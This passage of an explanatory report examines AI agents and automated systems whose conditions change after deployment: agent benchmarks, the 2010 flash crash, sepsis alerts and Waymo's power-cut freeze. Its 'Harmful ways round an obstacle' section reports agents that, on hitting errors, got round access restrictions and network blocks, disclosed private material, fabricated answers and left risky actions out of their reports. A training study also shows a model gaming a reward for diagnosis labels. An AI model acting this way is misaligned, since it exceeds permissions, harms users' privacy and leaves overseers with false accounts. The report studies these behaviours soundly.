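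In the games, the researchers also chose which feature to change. A deployed system depends on many features that never varied in training, and Shah and colleagues give the absence of a pandemic as an example. They suggest measuring what fraction of such features cause a wrong goal to appear when they change. This would miss cases where the reward itself is wrong in the new conditions, as in Lavaland, a grid world whose designers wrote the reward before they thought of lava.

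## Experiments with language-model agents whose environment changes unannounced

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, by typing commands or calling other tools and reading the results. Unlike the game-playing agents, it can read an error message and look for the cause, so it might cope better with a changed environment. Two studies from September and October 2026 tested this by changing the environment without telling the agent. The written objective stayed correct in both, so they mostly concern strategies that stopped working, and an agent that failed got a lower score. Other experiments from 2026 measured whether agents do harm when something in their environment stops working or when an organisation replaces a rule.

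### Breaking one assumption

Singh and colleagues built their tests from three collections of tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, such as summarising log files or starting a server. Their program, AGNI, uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 to find an assumption behind a successful attempt and change the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. The assumptions concern what the agent will find, which tools it can use, what it may do, and what effects its commands will have. AGNI keeps a pair of original and changed tasks only if three conditions hold.

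1. GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight attempts at the original task.
2. In the changed environment, the task's original solution fails and a new one that GPT-5.5 has written passes.
3. GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight attempts at the changed task, with no notice of the change. Every successful attempt has to deal with the change, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI saved the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters. The usual search command then reports zero matches, without an error message. In one attempt, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the raw bytes, converted the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero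 counts as suspect, but kept running the same kind of search and concluded that the words weren't there.

The final test sets contained 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted every task five times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
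|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
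| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set, but the drops were not proportional to the original scores. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 but far fewer of the changed ones. A company that chose an agent by its score in a stable environment could therefore choose the wrong one for an environment that changes.

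These drops don't measure how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail, because AGNI discards any change that leaves the original solution working. The comparison also favours GPT-5.5, since AGNI keeps only tasks that GPT-5.5 can solve both before and after the change. But the changes were relevant to the other models too, since in each set every model used the changed part of the environment in at least 90% of its attempts. A language model rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

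When the instruction stated the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the performance they had lost on Endless Terminals, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. At that average, a model that had fallen from 80% to 50% would recover to about 71.5%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what had changed, but some remained even when the models knew.

### From noticing to revising

An agent can notice that something is wrong without finding out what has changed. Singh and colleagues had a language model read each attempt at the changed Endless Terminals tasks and mark how far the agent got in dealing with the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something unexpected had happened about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and found a strategy that got past the problem in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1%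 for Grok-4.20.

Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after diagnosing the problem, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised its strategy without a diagnosis. The model that marked the attempts was based on GPT-5.5, so it may have followed GPT-5.5's reasoning more easily than Grok-4.20's. The automatic grader's scores, which this bias would not affect, also dropped much more for Grok-4.20 than for GPT-5.5.

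More reasoning between steps helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest. Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium setting and slightly worse at the highest.

Two attempts by Kimi-2.6 at the same task show how an agent can have all the information it needs and still stop too early. The agent had to recover an updated biography, which mentioned Stanford, from the history of a website's files in Git, a program that keeps old versions and combines them. AGNI had switched on a feature that makes Git reuse earlier decisions about conflicting edits, and the earlier decision was to keep the old biography. In both attempts, the agent saw a notice that Git had reused a decision, read the biography and recognised the old text. In one, it then compared the text with the request and fetched the update. In the other, it accepted Git's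 message that the conflict was resolved and declared the task complete.

### Training for change

Singh and colleagues also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The table shows results on Endless Terminals for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO and ECHO are training methods.

| Training | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Gap in points |
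|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| Half ordinary tasks, half different tasks in changed environments, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Every task in both versions, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Ordinary training with GRPO improved the model much more on the original tasks than on the changed ones, which widened the gap. But it did not make the model worse at adapting, since the model solved about a fifth as many changed tasks as original ones both before and after. Training on changed environments raised this proportion to about half. The benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, which the model had not trained on, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 4.1% or 5.0%.

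Rewarding the outward signs of adaptation reduced success on changed tasks. The researchers first had the model label each command with a purpose, such as "diagnose" or "revise", while still rewarding only completed tasks. Success on changed tasks rose to 37.9%. They then added a small reward for trying new fixes after a failure, provided the model had also used one of these two labels after that failure. The model now labelled a command as diagnosis or revision soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. Diagnosis had accompanied success before it was rewarded, but the label became a poor guide to success once it earned reward, much as Goodhart's law would suggest.

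### A hidden rule that changes

Unlike the terminal tasks, where something is already different when the agent starts, *AdaExploreBench* lets the agent learn how its environment works and then changes it partway through. In one scenario, the agent is a factory planner who chooses among four options for each order, ranging from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another production line. Each case comes with eight numbers, such as the hours of work left, and a hidden rule uses three of them to determine how good each option is.

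The agent handles 12 batches of eight cases and, after each batch, sees the utility it earned. Before a batch, it can also invent up to 16 test cases and see the utility of all four options for each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the three relevant numbers stops mattering, another number replaces it, and the effect of one of the other two relevant numbers reverses. The agent doesn't know in advance whether or when this will happen.

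The main score is calibrated accuracy,

CA = (p − b) / (1 − b).

Here p is the average quality of the agent's choices, on a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and b is the average quality of random choices. If the agent's choices averaged 0.7 and random choices averaged 0.4, its calibrated accuracy would be 50%. For a second score, change recognition, the agent states which numbers matter and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The researchers compare the two statements with the three real changes, and the score is low if the agent misses changes or reports false ones.

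| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Same statement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 33.3% |

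The last column shows the share of episodes in which the agent gave the same statement twice, which amounts to reporting no change. A low share isn't always a good sign, because a model that is guessing may also give two different statements. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rarely gave the same statement twice but recognised few of the real changes.

Six of the models performed clearly better than chance before the change. Their calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and in the last two batches each model was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

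The researchers reran seven of the models on easier versions of the test. When the rule never changed, calibrated accuracy was 5.3 points higher on average. When the rule did change but the agent could look back at all its past cases and choices, which the standard test hides, the average gain was 10.3 points. The main text gives 6.2 and 9.4 points, for six of the seven models. The effects varied widely between models. Without a rule change, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points and GPT-6-Sol only 0.6. Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points when it could look back at past cases. It almost stopped repeating its old tests after the change, and may have relied on cases that the new rule had made misleading.

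Requiring agents to run more tests didn't help. Calibrated accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, too little to distinguish from chance, and GPT-6-Sol's fell by 7.9. Repeating an old test was more informative than running a new one, because a different result for the same case shows directly that the rule has changed. Models performing above the lowest level recognised more of the changes in episodes where they repeated more tests.

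Agents identified 33.5% of the factors that started or stopped mattering, but only 10.8% of those whose effect reversed. In one factory episode, GPT-6-Sol had correctly learned that falling output on a production line called for stronger action. After the change, rising output called for it instead. The agent then ran two tests that differed only in whether output was rising or falling, and the results favoured stronger action when it was rising. It still moved an order with sharply falling output to another line, which earned −0.33 when the best option would have earned 0.5. At the end of the episode, it still reported that falling output called for stronger action.

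In both studies, the agent often received evidence of the change, as an error message, a strange result or a lower utility, but did not revise its strategy. Giving a system a reference point therefore does not ensure that the system will use it. If the parcel company gave its dispatch system a daily count of returned parcels, it could not assume that the system would change its routes when the count rose. The agents in these studies also had an advantage that the dispatch system lacks. Their objective was still right, so pursuing it more successfully meant doing what the researchers wanted.

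### Harmful ways round an obstacle

Both studies measure failed tasks or poor choices, not harm. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a document from a website, and simulated common errors, such as a missing file or one the agent lacked permission to read. Nobody was trying to mislead the agent. In several of the tasks, the sensible response was to stop and tell the user.

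In 1,297 (64.9%) of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk. Agents searched through unrelated files and websites, contacted strangers without permission, got round access restrictions, disclosed private material or made false claims about their results. They left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports to the user. More reasoning time did not make the risky behaviour less common.

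The researchers also examined 406 successful runs of the same tasks without an error and found one harmful behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, so the errors were clearly the cause. The exact rate of harmful behaviour is less certain because a language model classified it. The model agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on the severity in 89.2%. When a second language model checked 150 of the runs with harmful behaviour, the two models agreed in 82% of them on whether there was any.

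The overall rate also depends on the mix of errors. For GPT-5, the main model in the study, more than half of the runs with errors involved a missing web page, which often led to harmful behaviour. A missing software library led to such behaviour in at most 6 of 72 runs. The errors were present from the start, so the experiment tests how agents respond to an obstacle, not whether they notice that a familiar environment has changed.

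Some actions that Jha and colleagues count as harmful would count as successful adaptation for Singh and colleagues. In the read-only folder example, an agent could adapt by restoring its own write permission. That is harmless on a test machine, but if an administrator had locked the folder on purpose, the agent would be overriding a rule. A high adaptation score therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

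A correct diagnosis doesn't prevent this kind of harm either. In one run that Jha and colleagues describe, an agent was looking for a file that had never existed. It worked out that the network was blocking a website, and it stopped. Because the user had switched on a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, it then started again and found a way round the block.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared visible faults with ones that are easy to miss. They ran four agents 2,100 times with faulty tools, and 17.3% of the runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When an agent was denied permission to read something, this happened in 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% the agent gave no result or said that the data was unavailable. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, 38.3% of runs ended with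 a false answer. One agent received half of a sales table, added it up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that agents work around refusals, because the two studies measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues graded only the final answer, so an agent that searched private files and then admitted failure would count as honest. The depot rule resembles the missing half of the table more than it resembles a refusal, because the scans keep arriving in the usual form and no error appears.

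*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that succeed even though the agent receives an error message. An agent that simply tries again may carry out the same action twice. The paper proposes a small program that checks whether the action has already taken effect before the agent repeats it.

An agent can also cause harm without lowering its score. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when a protective step such as a backup failed, agents sometimes carried on without it. The agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where this happened.

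### Acting on a rule that no longer applies

In the experiment closest to the depot rule, organisations replace one of their own rules. Many agents keep a long-term memory of facts in a separate database. When a fact changes, some of these databases keep the old record and mark it as no longer valid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. They stored an old policy, marked as revoked, together with its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release and the new one didn't. An agent then received an ordinary request, searched the database and chose between an action the new policy allowed and one it prohibited.

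Two of the five memory systems returned both policies, one of them only because the researchers had switched off its usual filter. Both systems put the revoked policy first. The agent saw the text of the two policies but not the mark or the dates, and it chose the prohibited action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). All nine models did this, at rates from 15.0% to 60.0%. Instructing the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced the overall rate only to 37.2%, because it couldn't tell which facts were outdated. When the database left out revoked records, the rate was zero.

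The information needed to avoid the mistake was always in the database, but the agent never received it. The failure therefore lies mostly in the connection between the database and the agent, although the differences between models suggest that some are more cautious than others when policies conflict. The study measured agents' choices between listed actions, so it shows what they would decide but not how much damage would follow.

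Working out which rule is current can itself go wrong. Shen and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and its memory and removes outdated records. When an early version found two conflicting policies with no dates, it used the order of the search results to decide which was newer. But search results are ranked by relevance, not date. With one database, the program removed the current policy and kept the old one, and the rate of prohibited actions rose from zero to 100%. The later version keeps both policies in such cases and reports the conflict.

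Agents can make a similar mistake with their own experience. In *CRAFT* (2026), a study of robot agents, one system relied on memories from before an unannounced rule change when it met a familiar situation again. Keeping more detailed memories may make such errors easier to correct. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on new games whose hidden rules stayed fixed, comparing those that kept complete records of earlier rounds with those that kept only summaries or lessons. In one run, an agent drew a general lesson from a single failure and ruled out many other moves, including one that would have worked. An agent with the complete record could have reconsidered. Complete records gave the best results for the model Kimi K3, but for Claude Opus 5, two of the methods that processed the records scored higher on average.

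Filtering out revoked rules works only after somebody has marked them as revoked. The parcel company never revoked "one point per scan", and the new rule about where couriers may scan doesn't contradict it. A program that looked for outdated or conflicting records would therefore keep both rules.

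## Deployed systems whose conditions changed

Experimenters know what they changed and when, but investigators of a deployed system have to work out afterwards how and when its conditions changed, mostly from records kept for other reasons. Good records exist for a selling program in the US market crash of 6 May 2010, for sepsis alerts in American hospitals during the first wave of COVID-19, and for Waymo's driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

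### A selling program that followed trading volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, major US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two US regulators, the CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) and the SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission), described what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch printed an edited version of their summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

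At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted protection against a further fall in the price of shares it owned.

It left the selling to a computer program. Engineers had designed the program rather than training it on data, so it had no learned goal that could differ from its instructions. Its objective was to sell at 9% of the total E-mini trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, said the program was meant to adapt to the market's liquidity, meaning how much people can sell without pushing the price down. This makes sense on an ordinary day, because heavy trading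 usually means that many people want to buy, and a seller who accounts for only 9% of it is unlikely to overwhelm them.

But volume counts trades, and the same contract can change hands many times. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. If the fund company sells a contract to one of these firms, which sells it to a second, which sells it to a third, the volume is three contracts, although nobody has bought one to keep. Let B be the number of contracts per minute that go to lasting buyers, and H the number that quick traders pass among themselves. The program's sales in the next minute are then

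0.09 × (B + H).

Suppose B and H are both 10,000, so the program sells 1,800 contracts. If B then falls to 5,000 and H rises to 35,000, it sells 3,600, twice as many, even though the number of lasting buyers has halved.

Something like this happened on 6 May. According to the summary in MarketWatch, high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold faster as the volume grew. Meanwhile, standing offers to buy E-minis, worth nearly $6 billion early that morning and $2.65 billion by 2:30, fell to about $58 million. The price dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The program's own sales were part of the volume it followed, so it also helped to break the relationship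 it relied on, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law.

The program met its written objective. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes and, by CME Group's figures, stayed below 9% of trading. For its previous sale of this size, the fund company used manual trading and several programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Only two single-day sales this large had occurred in the E-mini in the previous 12 months, so there was little experience of how such a program would behave in a weak market.

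A safeguard at the exchange was the first thing to interrupt the fall. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that it pauses trading when a cascade of waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, 6 index points in either direction for the E-mini. At 2:45:28, about 13 minutes after the sale began, it stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and then recovered. The safeguard's rule was based on price, so it responded to a problem that the program ignored. But it did not stop the program, which went on selling until about 2:51.

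In the market for individual shares, similar safeguards made matters worse. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 level, including some at a penny and others at $100,000.

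On 6 May 2010, market participants knew within minutes that something had gone wrong, but the explanation took almost five months. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final findings to 30 September.

#### How much the program contributed

CME Group disputed the program's importance. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's volume, that the fund company made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of its selling took place while the price was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its last point agrees with the regulators' figures, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

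These percentages may understate the program's effect because they divide by total volume, the same measure that misled the program. If most trades in those minutes were between short-term traders passing contracts to each other, a seller could make less than 5% of the sales and still supply much of what was bought by traders who kept their contracts. The regulators' staffs therefore also looked separately at traders who were building up or reducing a position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. Without the program's 35,000, the other sellers would have sold about 45,000, and the buyers could have taken them all. This assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way, though some were probably reacting to the falling price.

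Later research mostly supports the regulators' account. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of high-frequency traders and slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts over four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. They also found that high-frequency traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before, so a change in those firms' behaviour does not explain the crash. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this paper, so its support is not independent.

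Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the full millisecond-by-millisecond record of orders and found it consistent with the regulators' explanation. They thought it highly unlikely that the crash was caused by Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the US government accused of placing large orders that he meant to cancel. They also found that reports of some share trades reached the market later and later as prices fell, and that prices recovered soon after the late reports began to carry a label. They could not tell whether the delays had frightened traders away or were only a result of the rush.

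Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that a sale of this size should have lowered the price by 0.61%, but the price fell by 5.12%. Their model leaves out the speed of a sale and the state of the market, and they suggest that the unusually rapid selling may have made the fall larger. If so, because the program ignored price and time, it did more harm than the size of its order would suggest.

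Another possible cause is that the links between markets failed. Arbitrageurs normally buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which keeps prices in line. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this activity broke down. An article on the findings in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

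The program probably helped set off the crash in a market that was already weak, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much of the crash it caused. Nobody can rerun the day without the program, and as Aldrich and colleagues note, outside researchers can't inspect the other algorithms that were trading.

### Sepsis alerts when the patients changed

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Many US hospitals use an AI system called the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. The study aligned the weeks by the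 date of the first COVID-19 case to compare hospitals that the virus reached at different times.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
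| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43% between the week beginning 21 days before the first case and the week beginning 21 days after it. The rise was well outside the usual variation, since the hospitals had between 863 and 983 alerts a day in each of the eight weeks before the first case.

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the cancellations alone would have left 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or about 14%. But cancellations only remove patients, so they can't explain 410 additional alerts a day. Those must reflect sicker patients, new kinds of patients or some other change in the data the model received.

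The model was still following its rule, but the researchers did not evaluate its accuracy, so the study could not establish whether the model was still finding sepsis. The additional alerts may have been false alarms triggered by COVID-19. They may also have been correct, since more than a quarter of the patients that US hospitals admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave either needed intensive care or died. The number of alerts is consistent with either explanation. If 200 of the original 953 alerts and 200 of the later 1,363 were correct, the share of correct alerts fell from 21% to 15%. If 450 of the later alerts were correct instead, the share rose to 33%.

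Even an alert that was correct by the model's definition of sepsis could prompt the wrong response. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their response to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19. Someone would have to decide whether the alerts should find every patient in danger or only those whom the usual response would help.

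Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. The alert count confirms that the pause coincided with a real increase, but not that the alerts were wrong. Even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and no measure of the model's accuracy would include that disruption.

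Hospitals might have questioned the alerts sooner if they had tracked the share of patients who had one. That share had been 9% or 10% for eight weeks, and across all the hospitals it reached 15% in the week that began 14 days after the first case. An alarm set at 12% would have sounded about a week before nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause the alerts. However, such a threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and an alarm would have been less reliable at smaller hospitals, where the share changed less consistently.

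### Robotaxis that asked for help together

Unlike the selling program, the robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, can ask a person when they are unsure. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution and found that they worked in smaller power cuts.

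On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected over 130,000 customers, and Waymo had more than 800 cars in its Bay Area fleet (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). According to Waymo, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars had frozen in the middle of rides across the city.

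A help desk like this works well as long as cars need help independently of each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars are on the road, each needs help 1% of the time, and 20 staff can each help one car at a time. On average, 8 cars need help. If they need it independently, more than 20 will need it at once less than 0.01% of the time, so after months of normal service, 20 staff would seem to be plenty. Then the power fails across the city and 20% of the cars, or 160, need help at once. If each answer takes a minute, the last car gets its answer after eight minutes, and by then more cars have reached traffic signals without power.

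Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some waiting robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Whether the cars were still meeting their objective depends on what it included. A score based on collisions or traffic offences might have shown nothing wrong, because waiting for an answer is cautious. But the fleet was failing as a taxi service, since it left passengers stuck. The incident is closer to a broken strategy than to an outdated objective, because getting people safely across the city was still the right goal, but the cars relied on a prompt answer from a person and didn't get one.

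People outside Waymo could see the problem in the street. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs the evening from text messages obtained by the *San Francisco Chronicle*. At 4 p.m., Waymo told the newspaper that its cars were still operating and that it was monitoring the situation. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused service at 6. At 8:24, the chief executive wrote that all the locations the mayor had reported were clear. Service resumed the next day.

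The pause therefore came at least two hours after a newspaper asked about the cars, and 14 minutes after the mayor's first message. Waymo's staff may have known about the backlog much earlier, because they were answering the requests. The company's published account omits when they noticed, how many requests there were and how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't work out what share of crossings went wrong.

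Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes two engineers who wanted regulators to respond. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that companies should have to prove they can handle an earthquake, which could cause problems for many more cars at once.

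Waymo's main technical remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. The cars should therefore make fewer requests in the next power cut, and people will probably check fewer crossings. This is an improvement only if the cars are nearly always right without a check. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not published how many of them involved a person.

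The remedy also addresses only one kind of shock. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. A flood is a different problem, so this doesn't show that the remedy for power cuts failed. But any event that affects a whole city can still put many cars in difficulty at once, whatever information they have about the electricity supply.

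### Cases that leave no record

Each of these cases was reported because somebody noticed a problem, so the cases can't show how often people notice. Suppose N systems do harm after a change and people notice a share d of them. The public record then contains about d·N cases. Ten reports could come from 10 harmful systems with d = 1 or from 1,000 with d = 0.01, and studying the reports more carefully won't reveal which.

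The cases that people notice are also unlikely to be typical. Traders were already watching prices, nurses could not avoid the alerts, and stationary cars blocked the street. People are less likely to report harm that builds up slowly or falls on those with no way to complain. Outdated objectives are especially likely to go unreported, because the system still scores well on the objective as written. The selling program is the closest of the three cases to an outdated objective, and people noticed it because the harm appeared within minutes in a price that the whole market follows. Even so, Aldrich and colleagues point out that someone who looked only at that day's opening and closing prices would have seen no sign of the chaos.

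Incident reports are better evidence of how a failure happens than of how often it happens. They can show that a failure has occurred outside a laboratory, in what order events unfolded, and what people could have seen at the time. They can also reveal mechanisms that an experimenter might not think to include, such as high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. They are weaker evidence of causes. Researchers were still arguing about what caused the 2010 flash crash more than a decade later.

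Before-and-after counts avoid part of the selection problem. Wong and colleagues counted alerts at all 24 hospitals, whether or not anyone there had complained, so the 43% rise doesn't depend on who noticed it. But complaints at one university had first drawn attention to the question. A count can also stay level while a system gets worse. If a sepsis model misses 50 more real cases each day and raises 50 more false alarms, the total number of alerts doesn't change. And the pandemic reached all of these hospitals, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the count can't separate the effect of the virus from the effects of other changes the hospitals made at the same time.

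Estimating d requires checking cases at random rather than waiting for complaints. The parcel company could do this with its phone calls to customers. If 500 calls revealed 95 missing parcels, and only 19 of those 95 customers had complained, d would be about 20%, and each complaint would represent about five missing parcels. Nobody found the selling program, the sepsis alerts or the stranded robotaxis through a random check of deployed systems, so we can't use them to estimate how often such systems do harm after their conditions change.

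## Tests of monitors that have no correct answers to compare with

Detecting failures that nobody would notice by chance requires an automatic monitor, and researchers have built several that work without labels. The impossibility results still apply, so each monitor relies on an assumption in place of the correct answers and fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Adding up evidence of a change

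CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard procedure for detecting a change soon after it happens. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. The monitor keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each observation x, it adds a number that is positive if x is more probable under the new conditions than under the old ones, and negative if x is less probable. The total never goes below zero:

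Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(P_new(xₜ) / P_old(xₜ))).

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold.

In the two-route example, roadworks raise the frequency of y, a broken parcel, from 50% to 90% of trips on the fast route. Each y adds ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, and each x subtracts about 1.61. Before the roadworks, an average trip lowers the total by 0.51, so it keeps returning to zero. Afterwards, an average trip raises it by

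0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37.

With a threshold of ln 10,000 (about 9.2), the alarm comes after roughly 25 trips. If nothing changes, false alarms are at least 10,000 trips apart on average. Lowering the threshold to ln 100 would halve the delay, but false alarms could then come as often as every 100 trips.

This calculation assumes that somebody records y. The faulty learned reward is 2 for both outcomes, so a log of the system's scores would contain only 2s, and CUSUM would detect no change.

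It also assumes that the designer knows the new frequency. If y rises only to 70%, the slow route is still the better choice, but an average trip now lowers the total slightly. The alarm then sounds only after an unusual run of broken parcels, which takes more than 150 trips on average. A monitor designed for 70% would need about 110 trips to detect that change and about 37 to detect a rise to 90%. Designers who are unsure of the new frequency can run several versions at once, but this produces more false alarms.

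### Comparing new inputs with old ones

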